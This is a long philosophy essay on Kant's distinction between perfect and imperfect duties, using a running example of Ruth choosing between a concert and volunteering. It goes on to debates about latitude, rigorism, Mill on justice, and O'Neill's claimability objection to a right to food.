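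This is a convincing reply to the charge that Kant permits the occasional murder. Galvin objects that Kleingeld's classification leaves out people who have adopted a maxim of helping others but sometimes pass up a chance to help for the sake of their own interests. Whether Kant allows this depends on how much latitude there is in helping others. The answer does not affect the case of killing, because someone who kills for convenience acts on a forbidden maxim either way.

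Kleingeld's reply leaves another difficulty. Korsgaard points out that murder is an injustice which the law may rightly prevent by force, whereas contradictions in the will give rise to duties to hold certain ends, and no law can make a person hold an end. Kleingeld suggests that the killer violates an imperfect duty, perhaps the duty to promote the happiness of others, although his maxim is what makes him blameworthy. This explains why killing for convenience is never permissible, but not why the state may use force to stop it.

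### People as ends

Kant returns to his four examples with another statement of the categorical imperative, known as the formula of humanity. It requires us to use humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". By humanity he means the capacity to set ends and pursue them by reason. According to the lexicon entry *Perfect duties (volkommene Pflichten)*, a person who violates a perfect duty treats someone merely as a means, and a person who violates an imperfect duty fails to treat someone as an end.

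If Ruth makes Mary a false promise, she uses Mary merely as a means, because Mary could not possibly agree to be treated this way or share the purpose of the deception. Kant says that someone who kills himself likewise uses himself merely as a means to keep his condition bearable until he dies. The formula of humanity gives a better account of murder than the universal law test, since the victim cannot share the killer's purpose, whether the killer wants to get a job or take revenge.

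The man who refuses to help does not use anyone. Kant admits that humanity could survive if people neither helped nor harmed each other, but he calls this only "negative" agreement with the idea that people are ends in themselves. Positive agreement also requires making other people's ends one's own as far as possible. The duty to develop one's talents is similar, because neglecting them is compatible with preserving humanity in oneself but does nothing to further it.

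In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant relied much more on the formula of humanity. Allen Wood observes in a note to his translation of the *Groundwork* that beneficence is the only ethical duty in the later book that Kant connects with the universal law test, and that he derives the rest from the idea of humanity as an end. So Kant kept the universal law argument from a world without help, even though it shows only that Ruth may not refuse everyone. The formula of humanity appears to require more of her. Kant writes that everyone should try to further the ends of others "as much as he can", which, taken literally, would leave her very little to spend on herself.

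## How much freedom Kant's imperfect duties leave

In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant returned to how much someone like Ruth must do for others. The book has two parts. The Doctrine of Right covers duties that other people may compel someone to perform, such as repaying a loan. The Doctrine of Virtue covers duties that a person can only impose on herself. Its introduction, which Thomas Abbott translated as *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, explains why helping others is a duty of this second kind and why it leaves Ruth some freedom. Scholars disagree about whether this includes the freedom to enjoy herself when she could be helping someone.

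### Why no one can force Ruth to care

If Ruth does not repay Mary, a court can take the 500 dollars from Ruth's account. It makes no legal difference whether Ruth pays out of respect for Mary's right or fear of the bailiffs. Kant says that a person with a right can demand that others act as the law requires, but not that they do so out of respect for the law.

A duty of virtue is a duty to adopt an end, which Kant defines as something a person chooses and acts to bring about. Other people can force Ruth to do things that serve their ends, but they cannot force her to make those ends her own, because adopting an end is a free choice. She can constrain herself to adopt an end, since that constraint comes from her own reason.

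Salam objects that people coerce each other into adopting ends all the time. Parents threaten to withhold sweets until a child tries to improve his grades, and governments tax emissions until factory owners aim to reduce them. Mary Gregor, who translated the *Metaphysics of Morals*, had defended Kant by arguing that the state can make her refrain from stealing, but cannot make her do so for the sake of keeping property secure. Salam replies that under a draconian law that confiscated something from every citizen whenever anyone stole anything, everyone would soon make the security of property their end.

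But they would want it only to protect their own belongings, just as the child wants good grades only to get sweets. Kant could say that Ruth's duty is to care about other people's happiness as an end in its own right, and that threats cannot make her do that. Salam answers that a state need not change anyone's ultimate ends. It could order people to give part of their income to charity, and Kant accepts that external laws may prescribe actions that lead to an end. This is a good answer, because Kant's argument shows that no one can force Ruth to be beneficent in his sense but leaves open whether someone may force her to give 500 dollars.

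### Two obligatory ends

Kant believes that everyone has a duty to adopt two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others, which philosophers call obligatory ends. To perfect themselves, people must develop their abilities and learn to do their duty because it is their duty. It is up to others to decide what makes them happy, but we may refuse to give them things that we don't think will do so, provided that they have no right to those things.

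Kant denies that the two ends, one's own perfection and other people's happiness, could be swapped for one's own happiness and other people's perfection. Ruth has no duty to pursue her own happiness, because she inevitably wants it already, and a duty constrains a person to adopt an end reluctantly. She also has no duty to make other people perfect, because a person's perfection consists in setting his own ends according to his own idea of duty, and no one else can do this for him. Ruth may have an indirect duty to look after her welfare, because pain and poverty tempt people to do wrong. In that case, Kant says, her end is her morality, and her happiness is a means to it.

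Kant argues that there must be some obligatory ends because every free action has an end. If no end were a duty, he says, every end would be valid only as a means to some other end, and there could be no categorical imperative. But a categorical imperative could still forbid certain actions whatever a person's ends were, as the prohibition on false promises does. For beneficence, Kant gives another version of the *Groundwork* argument, which is based on our need for other people's help.

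Imperfect duties leave latitude because they are duties to adopt ends. Ruth must adopt the maxim of promoting other people's happiness. Many actions would promote it, some more than others, and a law that prescribes only the maxim cannot determine which of them she must perform. Kant says the same about developing one's talents. No principle of reason prescribes how far a person must go, and people's circumstances differ so much that the choice of occupation is largely up to them. For the same reason, he sets no exact limit on how much Ruth must sacrifice for others, though he does not require her to give up her "true needs".

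### Merit, weakness and vice

For Kant, fulfilling an imperfect duty earns merit, which he writes as +a. Not fulfilling it is only a lack of moral worth, or 0, unless the person makes it her principle not to fulfil such duties. She then incurs demerit, or −a, and Kant calls this vice.

Suppose Ruth has a sick neighbour. If she visits him because it is her duty, she scores +a. If she means to visit him but can't bring herself to go, she scores 0, and Kant would say that she lacks moral strength. If she decides that other people's illnesses are never her concern, she scores −a.

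Kant is stricter about duties of right than about imperfect duties. In a passage Salam quotes, he says that someone who does exactly what the law requires has only done what he owes, and someone who does less is culpable. Ruth therefore earns no merit merely by repaying Mary, but a single default earns her demerit. She can earn merit by paying out of respect for Mary's right, since Mary can demand the money but not that motive.

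### Perfect duties that no court can enforce

Kant's duties of right and duties of virtue do not correspond exactly to perfect and imperfect duties, although he sometimes writes as if they did and says that only imperfect duties are duties of virtue. As Edwards points out in *Imperfect Duties Alone Are Duties of Virtue?*, the first duties that Kant discusses in the main text of the Doctrine of Virtue include perfect duties to oneself, such as the duties not to commit suicide, not to lie and not to be servile. These duties rule out particular kinds of action, as perfect duties do, but Kant does not think that anyone else may enforce them.

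Gregor suggested that Kant made an exception for duties to oneself because no one else can enforce them. Salam objects that others can enforce them, since some states punish people for intoxicating themselves. Salam also points out that Kant exempts some perfect duties to others, namely the duties of respect, which forbid arrogance, defamation and ridicule. If Ruth makes fun of a colleague's stammer, she violates a perfect duty to him, but on Kant's view a court may not enforce it.

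According to Rivera's *Kantian Ethical Duties* (2006), Gregor called these duties an "anomaly" and assigned them to moral philosophy in general, while Onora O'Neill suggested dropping the distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. Another possible solution relies on Kant's remark that not every ethical duty is a duty of virtue, because duties of virtue concern an obligatory end. The prohibition on suicide could then be ethical without being a duty of virtue. But Salam quotes a later passage in which Kant says that negative duties to oneself are duties of virtue too.

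Kant's vocabulary is inconsistent here, but the classification that best fits his examples is the one Hope adopts, following Marcus Willaschek. On this view, all duties of right are perfect duties, but some perfect duties are not duties of right.

### Twelve criteria or one?

Enforceability is one of the twelve criteria that Salam finds in Kant. He tests each and rejects nine. The table lists all twelve with his verdict on each.

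| | Perfect duties | Imperfect duties | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No one can conceive of the opposed maxim as a universal law | One can conceive of it but not will it | Rejects: the test gives wrong results |
| 2 | Leave no latitude | Leave latitude | Keeps, after an amendment |
| 3 | Allow no exceptions | Allow exceptions | Keeps |
| 4 | Others may compel performance | Others may not | Rejects: duties of respect do not fit |
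| 5 | Any motive will do | The motive must be respect for duty | Rejects: morally, every duty calls for this motive |
| 6 | Someone has a right to performance | No one has | Rejects: Kant's use of "right" is inconsistent |
| 7 | Someone has a right to compel performance | No one has | Rejects, for the same reason |
| 8 | Fulfilment is mandatory | Fulfilment is supererogatory | Rejects: no argument for it succeeds |
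| 9 | Forbid actions | Require actions | Rejects: contracts and taxes require actions |
| 10 | Preserve humanity | Further humanity | Rejects: saving a life preserves humanity |
| 11 | Govern actions | Govern maxims | Rejects: perfect duties govern maxims too |
| 12 | Govern actions | Prescribe ends | Keeps |

Salam's most surprising verdict is the first, because the *Groundwork* relies on that criterion. He argues that a contradiction in conception shows only that people may not always make false promises, and that they could all make them occasionally without destroying the practice of lending. Suppose lenders like Mary charge 50 dollars for a loan of 500, and borrowers default on one loan in twelve. Eleven honest borrowers pay 550 dollars in interest, which more than covers the 500 lost on the twelfth. In general, if borrowers default once in every *T* loans of size *X* with interest *k*,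 lending is profitable when *k*(*T* − 1) is greater than *X*. (Salam's own formula has 2*X*, because he subtracts the lost loan twice, but this doesn't affect his point.)

The calculation works against a maxim of lying once in a while. Salam admits that the result is less clear for Kant's own example, the maxim of lying whenever one is short of money, because it depends on how often people are in need.

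Hope, who does not discuss Salam's list, argues that Kant has a single distinction with several aspects. He takes the first criterion as the definition and tries to derive two others from it. Ruth can go without stealing from anyone, but she cannot help everyone, so an imperfect duty requires extra judgement about whom to help and how to combine helping with her other duties.

Hope thinks this explains why Kant calls perfect duties essential and imperfect ones non-essential. Ruth may pass up a chance to help one person because she is helping another, and still do everything morality requires of her. The same point explains why people can be more or less virtuous in fulfilling imperfect duties, since they can exercise this judgement more or less well.

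Hope accepts that an imperfect duty can sometimes require a particular act. If someone collapses in front of Ruth and she could easily call an ambulance, she cannot refuse and still claim to have adopted the maxim of helping others. He also accepts that perfect duties can admit of degrees. A person who never uses violence fulfils a perfect duty, but someone who also campaigns against a violent police force does more to fulfil the same duty. This example is less convincing, because protecting people from other people's violence looks like a separate duty. Hope replies that we live within shared institutions, so no one can sharply separate her own conduct from her response to what others do.

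Hope shows that three of Kant's criteria can fit together, which weakens Salam's charge of inconsistency. But Hope's account depends on the first criterion, so he would need to answer Salam's objections to it. He also sets aside a conflict that Salam finds between two surviving criteria. On Salam's account of latitude, Ruth may sometimes decline to help simply because she would rather do something else, but on his account of exceptions she may decline only to fulfil another duty.

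### Two sentences on one page

Suppose Ruth has a free Thursday evening. She could go to a concert for pleasure or serve dinner at a homeless shelter that is short of volunteers. She is not exhausted, she has made no promises and nobody is in immediate danger. She cares about other people's happiness and already helps at the shelter twice a month. May she go to the concert?

In a *Groundwork* footnote, Kant defines a perfect duty as one that "allows no exception in the interest of inclination." This suggests that an imperfect duty does allow exceptions for inclinations, such as wanting to hear some music. Galvin reasonably asks why else Kant would have picked this feature to distinguish the two kinds of duty. But the footnote is only moderately good evidence, because Kant doesn't say that imperfect duties allow exceptions. In the same footnote, he also puts off the full division of duties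 to a future *Metaphysics of Morals*, which is why Salam treats the later book as Kant's considered view.

The crucial passage is in *The Metaphysics of Morals* at 6:390 (the volume and page in the standard German edition). Kant says that a law for maxims leaves latitude because "it cannot definitely assign how and how much we should do" to promote the end. In the next sentence he says that this latitude is not a permission to make exceptions to the maxim, "but only the permission to limit one maxim of duty by another", for example to limit love of one's neighbour by love of one's parents.

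The first sentence seems to let Ruth decide how often to help at the shelter. The second seems to let her stay away only because of another duty, and she has no duty to enjoy a concert.

### The rigorist reading

Rigorists rely on the second sentence. They hold that Kant lets us pass up a chance to help only if helping is impossible or conflicts with another moral consideration. On this reading, Ruth has to go to the shelter on Thursday or do something else that serves an obligatory end.

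Timmermann (2018), in *Autonomy, Progress and Virtue*, accepts that Kant's ethics is very demanding, though not excessively so, and denies that latitude makes it less demanding. Galvin reports that, on Timmermann's view, an imperfect duty gives a person an "obligating reason" to help, which becomes an actual obligation unless stronger moral reasons or physical impossibility defeat it. Kleingeld holds that not helping is permissible only when a person has adopted the maxim of beneficence and another maxim of duty limits it. Her example of Immanuela, who puts off helping others while she studies for her exams, meets this condition because developing one's talents is a duty.

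The rigorist reading leaves Ruth some choices. In one of Timmermann's examples, a person who ought to give money may choose between Oxfam and the German charity Brot für die Welt if both are effective, but he must give it to one of them. Likewise, Ruth could choose between two shelters that need her equally.

Timmermann also relies on Kant's view that nothing in conflict with the moral law has any value. In an essay on theory and practice, Kant writes that when our ends collide with the law of duty, preferring duty is the only state that is good in itself. As Galvin replies, this argument assumes what rigorists have to prove. If the duty of beneficence allows Ruth a free evening, her wish to hear the concert doesn't collide with it.

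Kant's remark in the *Groundwork* that we have a duty to help "where one can" does not settle the question either. Timmermann takes it to support his reading, but Galvin points out that Kant did not write "whenever one can".

A draft of the Doctrine of Virtue gives rigorists better evidence. In it Kant says that a law of wide obligation leaves the kind and degree of action to a person's judgement, but commands as much as is possible under the given conditions. This suggests that Ruth must go to the shelter if she can. Galvin admits that the passage is very hard to reconcile with his own reading. He replies that Kant left it out of the published book, which is a good reason to give it less weight but not to ignore it.

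The main objection to the rigorist reading is that it leaves people hardly any room to do things just because they like them. Ruth can almost always do something for somebody, and when she can't, she can usually improve herself. Timmermann suggests that there are probably many situations in which no available action would count as acting on an imperfect duty. Galvin finds this wildly implausible, especially for people in affluent countries.

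Kant does not seem to have wanted this result. He mocks the "fantastically virtuous" man who sees a duty at every step and cannot be indifferent to whether he drinks beer or wine, which is good evidence that Kant thought some choices were morally indifferent. But in this example both drinks agree with the man, and no one else's welfare seems to be at stake. A rigorist can accept that Ruth may choose her drink and still insist that she go to the shelter. Lecture notes that Galvin quotes give the latitudinal reading stronger support. In them, Kant speaks of paying no heed to "a case of distress that I had no obligation to relieve". If rigorists are right, there should be very few such cases.

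### The latitudinal reading

Latitudinal readers think Kant sometimes lets us pass up a chance to help in order to pursue our own permissible aims. On this reading, Ruth may go to the concert because she has the happiness of others as an end and acts on it at other times.

In the classic statement, a 1971 article quoted by Salam, Thomas Hill distinguishes three kinds of latitude. Ruth may have to judge whether a principle applies to her situation. She may be free to choose among several ways of satisfying it. She may also be free to do or not do an act that falls under the principle, as she pleases, provided she is ready to do acts of that sort on other occasions. Hill thinks every duty has the first two kinds of latitude and only imperfect duties have the third.

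Hill's claim needs a restriction. If Ruth saw a small child fall into a pool, she would not be free to leave the child there because she planned to help someone else tomorrow. Salam therefore amends the claim to say that an imperfect duty gives a person this freedom only on some occasions. The amendment does not change what Ruth may do on Thursday, since no one at the shelter is in that kind of danger.

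The best textual support for this reading comes from the published Doctrine of Virtue, where Kant describes latitude in similar terms several times, usually without saying that only another duty may limit what we do. He says that beneficence has a latitude within which a person may do more or less, and that the duty to develop one's talents determines nothing about the kind and extent of one's actions. According to one set of notes on his lectures, wide laws leave a person the freedom "to do or omit". These notes are weaker evidence than the book because Kant did not write them, but they state the latitudinal view more directly than anything he published.

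Galvin still has to explain the second sentence at 6:390, which he reads as a warning not to confuse using our latitude with giving up the maxim. When another duty limits Ruth's beneficence, she remains committed to helping others, and Galvin takes this as one example of how a person can do less without abandoning the duty. If Ruth's maxim is to help others but not on every occasion, going to the concert is not an exception to it.

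This is a plausible account of the words about exceptions, but it doesn't explain the word "only" in the second half of the sentence. Galvin says in a note that if Kant were stating a necessary condition, one would expect the German word *nur* ("only"), and that it is missing. But another of his notes quotes the German for this clause, and it includes *nur*. He tries to soften the sentence by translating it as a remark about one maxim narrowing another, with no mention of permission. Even so, the only limit Kant mentions is another maxim of duty, so this sentence remains the best evidence for the rigorists.

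Galvin makes a stronger case about Kant's example in brackets. Kleingeld takes it to be about the duties of parents, but Kant is talking about love for one's parents, which means that Ruth may do more for her father than for a stranger. Galvin's correction doesn't help Ruth justify the concert, though, because he counts her love for her father as part of the duty of beneficence.

Galvin also objects to the rigorists that if a weightier duty limits Ruth's beneficence, she is obliged to follow it, so it is odd for Kant to call this a permission. Her only freedom would be in how to carry out the weightier duty, and perfect duties leave that freedom too. The objection works when one duty clearly outweighs the other, but two imperfect duties may be evenly matched. If Ruth could spend Thursday either practising Spanish or helping at the shelter, a rigorist could say that she has a real choice,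 which she never has about whether to repay Mary on the due date.

Both sides also appeal to Kant's scores. An evening at the concert would earn Ruth 0, and Galvin argues that this makes it permissible, since Kant reserves demerit for people who refuse to help on principle. Kleingeld takes the missing moral worth to be a violation of duty. In Abbott's translation, the passage slightly favours Kleingeld. Kant gives the score of 0 to the "transgression" of an imperfect duty, and a few lines later he defines a transgression as any action contrary to duty. He also explains the score by a lack of moral strength. That fits Ruth staying on the sofa when she meant to visit her neighbour, but hardly fits someone using a freedom that her duty gives her. So a score of 0 doesn't prove that she did nothing wrong. But Kant doesn't say here that everyone who goes to a concert commits a transgression, which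 is the point in dispute.

### Judging what to do and how often

In *Judgment, Latitude, and Kant's Distinction between Perfect and Imperfect Duties*, Dunn (2026) argues that scholars have confused latitude with judgement. He distinguishes types of act, such as repaying a loan, from particular acts, such as handing Mary 500 dollars on Monday.

The duty to repay Mary specifies a type of act, but Ruth still has to use what Dunn calls subsumptive judgement to find a particular act that counts as repaying. Leaving the cash on Mary's doorstep would not count if a passer-by took it. The duty of beneficence specifies only an end, so Ruth must first decide what type of act will promote it, such as volunteering or giving money. Dunn calls this latitudinal judgement. She then needs subsumptive judgement to find a particular act of that type.

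Dunn separates latitude about how to fulfil a duty from latitude about when and how often to do so. This improves on Hope's claim that imperfect duties make extra demands on judgement, because it identifies an extra step. It also shows where rigorist and latitudinal readers of Kant disagree. Both allow Ruth to choose between the shelter and some other way of helping, but they disagree about whether she may choose not to help at all on an evening when she could.

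He also distinguishes two claims that people call rigorism. One is that a duty itself has no exceptions, and the other is that a person may never leave out a particular act that would fulfil it. Galvin can accept the first and deny the second. Ruth's duty to have others' happiness as an end applies every day, but it doesn't follow that she must spend Thursday promoting it. This makes his reading of the words about exceptions more attractive, although "only" remains a problem for it.

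### Ruth's Thursday

The two readings give the same answer in most versions of the case.

| Why Ruth goes to the concert | Rigorist reading | Latitudinal reading |
|---|---|---|
| She would enjoy it, and she often helps at other times | She may not | She may |
| Her lonely father wants her company | She may | She may |
| She is training as a musician and will learn from it | She may | She may |
| She is so worn down that she will soon neglect her duties without a rest | She may | She may |
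| She thinks that homeless people are no concern of hers | Her maxim is wrong | Her maxim is wrong |

The fourth case relies on the indirect duty to look after one's own welfare. A rigorist could use it to allow Ruth many concerts, but only if she needed them to keep doing her duty, and not just because she likes music.

Kant's published work clearly supports the conclusions that Ruth may not be indifferent to other people's happiness and that no rule fixes the kind or amount of help she must give. It is less clear whether pleasure alone is a good enough reason for her to go to the concert. Galvin thinks most of the evidence is on his side, but doubts that anyone can conclusively attribute either reading to Kant. That seems right. The word "only" at 6:390 is strong evidence that pleasure is not enough, but Kant also says repeatedly that a person may do more or less, which is evidence that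 it is. He never discusses a case quite like Ruth's.

Even the latitudinal reading does not let Ruth do as little as she likes. Galvin says that a five-dollar cheque from Elon Musk to Oxfam would hardly count as acting beneficently. If Ruth spent every free evening at a concert and never did anything for anyone, she could not plausibly say that the happiness of others was one of her ends.

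## Duties that someone can claim and duties that no one can

Suppose Ruth spends every free evening at a concert and never helps anyone. On either reading of Kant she has failed in a duty, but it is harder to say whether she has wronged anyone. If she kept Mary's 500 dollars, Mary could complain that Ruth had wronged her. It is less clear that a hungry stranger abroad could complain, since he has never heard of Ruth and is only one of the many people she might have helped. Some philosophers use this difference to divide duties into perfect ones, which correspond to a right that some person holds, and imperfect ones, which do not.

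### Mill on justice and generosity

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known statement of this view in the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he asks what distinguishes justice from the rest of morality. He thinks compulsion cannot distinguish it, because compulsion is part of the idea of any duty. When we call an act wrong, we imply that the person ought to suffer for it in some way, through the law, other people's opinion or their own conscience. Mill therefore finds in every duty something like the compulsion that Grotius had used to pick out perfect duties, though he includes social disapproval and guilt as well as the courts and armies that Grotius meant.

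Mill then surveys the things people call unjust, such as taking someone's property, breaking faith with him, or treating him worse than he deserves. In each case Mill finds a wrong and "some assignable person who is wronged". Even an official who treats one applicant too well wrongs the other applicants. We must also practise charity, but not towards any definite person or at any set time, so no one has a moral right to it. Mill concludes that justice differs from generosity because it involves "a right in some person, correlative to the moral obligation". Legal philosophers used such a right to define duties of perfect obligation, though Mill considers the term ill-chosen.

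The criterion doesn't determine who has rights. Mill treats gratitude as an acknowledged case of justice, so the colleague who helped Ruth move house would have a claim on her, but Grotius and Herman both deny that he has one.

Mill also considers a moralist who says that mankind in general has a right to all the good we can do. He replies that this moralist has turned generosity into a debt, and so into justice. That seems correct, but someone could make a more modest claim, such as that a starving person has a right to a meal. Mill's only reply to this is his premise that we are not bound to be generous to any given individual, which anyone making that claim would dispute.

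He warns that anyone who draws the line elsewhere will end up merging all morality into justice. Some philosophers now accept a view close to this. Schaab (2022), in *Moral Obligation*, describes the relational account of R. Jay Wallace and Ariel Zylberman, on which every moral obligation is owed to someone who has a claim. In an example Schaab takes from Stephen Darwall, Arnold is standing on Bella's foot. The world would be better if he moved, which gives him and any bystander who could shift him the same reason to act. But the obligation to move falls on Arnold in particular, and Bella can hold him to account if he ignores it.

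The relational account explains Bella's complaint well. To extend it to charity, we would have to identify whose claim Ruth ignored by going to all those concerts, or deny that she had a duty. Schaab defends Darwall's rival account, which bases obligations on what people may legitimately demand of one another. On that account, Ruth could have a duty of charity that anyone may demand she fulfill, although no one can demand to be the person she helps.

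### A tenth of one's income

Suppose morality required everyone to give exactly a tenth of their income to Oxfam by the end of December. Ruth would have to give 5,000 dollars. No hungry person would have a right to the money, and suppose Oxfam wouldn't either. Ruth's duty would be imperfect by Mill's criterion, but she would have no more latitude than she has with Mary's loan.

Schroeder makes this objection with a fixed gift of 1,000 dollars to Oxfam. A duty can name a recipient without giving that recipient a claim, so Ruth's duty can specify where her money goes even if no particular person has a right to it. Schroeder suspects that many people who define imperfect duties by the absence of a right are thinking of latitude instead. They may assume that if no particular person has a right to Ruth's money, her duty must let her choose what to do with it.

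Mill introduces imperfect duties as those whose occasions we may choose, then turns to the "more precise language" of rights as if it described the same distinction. He could answer that he only wanted to separate justice from generosity, and his criterion, whether someone has a right, may well do that. But then we can't infer from it that Ruth may decide how much to give.

### O'Neill's four classes

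Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher in the Kantian tradition, combines the criterion of rights with a distinction between universal duties, which everyone has, and special duties like Ruth's to Mary, which only some people have. A duty of either kind is perfect if it is owed to everyone or to specified individuals, and imperfect if it does not specify who is to benefit. In her Holberg Prize lecture, *Justice without Ethics* (2017), O'Neill says that certain perfect duties specified who could claim their performance.

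| | Perfect | Imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Not to assault anyone. Every person has a right against assault. | To help people in need. No one has a corresponding right. |
| Special | To repay Mary. Mary has a right to the money. | A teacher's duty to give extra time to some struggling pupils. No pupil has a corresponding right. |

A teacher with thirty pupils has a duty to stay behind after school with some of them, but she cannot do so with all of them. This duty is special because someone who isn't a teacher doesn't have it, but no particular pupil can insist that she stay behind with him on a given afternoon.

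By this classification, a parent's duty to bring up a child is perfect because the parent owes it to that child, even though the parent is free to choose between the movies and the creek. O'Neill mainly asks whether a duty has identifiable people who can claim it, and a duty can have them while leaving a lot of choice about how to perform it.

### Who must feed a hungry person?

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that everyone has a right to an adequate standard of living, including food. O'Neill doubts that this right exists before institutions create it. Philosophers call her argument the claimability objection. Rettig (2022) presents it in two steps in *Defending the "claimability objection" from non-conventional arguments*.

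1. If someone has a right to something, some other person or body has a duty to respect or provide it.
2. It must be clear enough who has that duty, or the holder of the right has no one to claim it from.
3. A right against assault meets this condition. Everyone has the duty, and each person can perform it for everyone else at once.
4. A right to food does not meet it in the same way, because no one can feed every hungry person.
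5. Without institutions, nothing determines who must feed whom.
6. So, until institutions settle this, a hungry person has no right to be fed, although other people have a duty to help the hungry.

O'Neill applies the same reasoning to children. She thinks we may all have a duty to care for children and to go to trouble for them in ways we need not for adults. We can't owe this to every child, since no one could fulfil such a duty. We also don't owe it only to children specified in advance, such as our own. On her view, the duty is incomplete until social arrangements connect particular children with particular adults.

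Suppose a small boy turns up alone in a town of 2,000 adults. All of them ought to care about what happens to him, but he can't say that looking after him is any particular adult's job. Then the council places him with a foster mother. She now has a special duty to him, and she wrongs him if she leaves him without supper.

O'Neill holds that an imperfect duty is required of us, even though it lets us choose whom to help and how. A townsman who would walk past any child in trouble has therefore violated it. But no child can claim or waive its performance, so she says that no right corresponds to it.

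Hope uses a rescue case to argue for the same conclusion. Sean, Vaughn and Bjorn are stranded on three rocks as the tide comes in, and a rescuer has time to reach only two of them. She saves Sean and Vaughn. Hope says that she has not wronged Bjorn, because she has done all that morality requires, and that Bjorn therefore had no right to be rescued. Since Sean and Vaughn were in the same position as Bjorn, they had no such right either.

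This argument doesn't establish its conclusion. Suppose Ruth owes 500 dollars to each of three people, loses her job and has only 1,000 dollars left. If she pays two of them, the third still had a right to his money. Hope could answer that Ruth still owes him the 500 dollars and can pay later, whereas no one can rescue Bjorn later. That difference is real, but it doesn't make the inference valid, because someone can go without what he has a right to even though nobody is to blame. The claimability objection is stronger than Hope's argument because it doesn't rely on scarcity alone. It also depends on whether people can tell who owes them something, as Ruth's creditors can.

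### How a tax assigns the duty

Suppose a parliament introduces a 1 percent income tax and sets up an agency to pay a food allowance to anyone who can't afford to eat. Ruth must now pay the treasury 500 dollars by a certain date. A hungry man who qualifies can apply to the agency and appeal if a clerk turns him away. One general duty has become two specific ones, Ruth's duty to pay the treasury and the agency's duty to pay him. He still has no claim against Ruth, and she can't deduct the cost of the lunch she bought him last week from her tax.

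The rate in this example is plausible. According to *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right* (Pogge 2007), an extra 0.9 percent of the world's product would have brought everyone above the World Bank's line of two dollars a day in 2001. High-income countries had 81 percent of the world's income, so a flat levy on them alone would have had to be about 1.1 percent, or roughly 550 dollars from someone on Ruth's salary. The figures are old and leave out the cost of running the scheme, and Pogge suspects that the World Bank undercounted the poor. Still, they show how a vague duty to relieve poverty could become a duty to pay a specific amount.

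No world agency collects such a levy. Boot, in *Subsistence Needs and Individual Duties*, concludes that until institutions pair particular people in need with particular duty-bearers, nearly all of an individual's duties to the global poor are duties of virtue. The main exception concerns direct harm. If an invading army burns a village's fields, it owes the villagers compensation. They can claim it without waiting for an institution to assign the duty, because the army became the duty-bearer by burning the fields.

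On O'Neill's view, a parliament could keep hungry people from having a right to food simply by never passing a law establishing one. She can say that its members would be violating a serious duty, since people who ought to help the hungry ought also to build the institutions needed to do so. But on her view they would not owe that duty to the hungry, which many will find hard to accept.

### Claims before anyone has assigned the duties

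Elizabeth Ashford believes that people in severe poverty already have claims of justice. In *The Inadequacy of our Traditional Conception of the Duties Imposed by Human Rights* (2006), she points out that the difficulty of finding a duty-bearer arises for rights against harm as well as rights to aid. Many of the worst harms today come from long causal chains involving huge numbers of people, few or none of whom we can single out as responsible for serious harm to any particular victim. If a right requires an identifiable duty-bearer, the victims have no right against being harmed in these ways. Ashford thinks they do have this right, and that institutions must often specify and allocate negative duties as well as positive ones.

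Pogge describes people who pollute a river and poison the fish that others downstream depend on. Suppose ten thousand households each pour a little waste into the river. No household's waste would kill a fish on its own, but the combined waste kills them all, and the village downstream goes hungry. The villagers seem to have a right that others not destroy their food supply. Yet until some authority sets a limit for each household, no one can say which households have poured in too much.

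O'Neill could reply that the villagers know whom to address. They can tell all ten thousand households to stop, and every household can comply at once, which is not true of a demand that everyone feed everyone. An authority would only make the duty more precise. This is a good answer if the households could easily stop altogether. But if they have to put some waste in the river to live, someone must divide up the amount the river can safely take, much as someone must divide up the work of feeding the hungry.

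She could also accept the comparison and say that the villagers' right is incomplete too. Ashford's argument relies on our being sure that victims of diffuse harm have rights, and someone who doubts this can treat both claims as urgent moral reasons that are not yet rights. That position is hard to accept, though, because it implies that people could destroy a village's livelihood without violating anyone's rights, provided that enough of them took part.

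Pogge makes a related point about the right to freedom from torture. Almost everyone accepts this right, but its wording leaves open whether other people must only refrain from torturing, or must also stop torturers and help to outlaw torture abroad. Henry Shue's argument about the cost of protecting rights supports the same point. O'Neill can answer that the core of the right is clear, since everyone must refrain from torture whatever else they have to do. Such a core is much harder to find in a right to food. Pogge's own example of a ruler who takes half the farmers' harvest for export and lets them starve is one candidate, but it concerns harm and not a failure to help.

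In a later paper, *An Analysis of The Nature of The Duties Imposed by Systemic Human Rights Violations*, Ashford lists four features that philosophers have attributed to perfect duties of justice: their function, being owed to someone, rightful enforceability, and specificity. She argues that systemic violations of human rights can create duties with all of these features except specificity. The remedy is to specify, allocate and enforce the duties that would amount to respecting the right. If Ashford is right, someone can have a claim to a duty that no one has yet made specific, whereas the exact tithe to Oxfam was specific but had no claimant.

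Another reply to O'Neill, which Rettig discusses, comes from the philosopher Stephanie Collins. She accepts that there is no human right to food before institutions create one, but she thinks each person in need has a different right. Every agent must give that person's need fair and reasonable consideration, and then act on the conclusion. Everyone owes this to everyone, so it is clear who the claim is against.

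Rettig objects that billions of people lack the time, education or information to deliberate in this way, but Collins could limit the duty to people who can. He also objects that we can never know whether other people have deliberated properly, but this shows only that such a right would be hard to monitor. His best objection is that a hungry person wants food, and a right to consideration provides much less than that. Collins admits this. Her proposal gives poor people a claim, but not the one that O'Neill and Ashford disagree about.

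### Two senses of "owed to"

The dispute depends partly on what it means to owe a duty to someone. De Kenessey (2024), in *Two concepts of directed obligation*, argues that the phrase has two meanings, which coincide for promises but not in every case.

In the constraint sense, Ruth owes Mary 500 dollars because Mary's right gives Ruth a reason to pay that doesn't depend on the payment doing any good. Mary can usually waive this right. If Ruth has an excellent reason not to pay, such as an emergency, and doesn't, she still owes Mary an explanation and perhaps compensation. In the accountability sense, Ruth owes Mary the money if Mary can fittingly demand it, resent Ruth for not paying without an excuse, and decide whether to forgive her.

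De Kenessey uses a case from Joel Feinberg to show that a duty can be owed to someone in one sense but not the other. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to stay alive. The owner's property right still counts against this, which is why the hiker has to compensate him. But he can't fittingly resent her, because she did what she ought to have done. She infringed a duty she owed him in the constraint sense, but not one she owed him in the accountability sense.

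Conversely, a drowning swimmer can fittingly resent someone who could throw her a life preserver and doesn't bother, even though De Kenessey thinks she has no constraint right to it. She has no such right, in De Kenessey's view, because the duty depends entirely on the good it would do. The duty disappears if she is only taking a swimming class and is in no danger.

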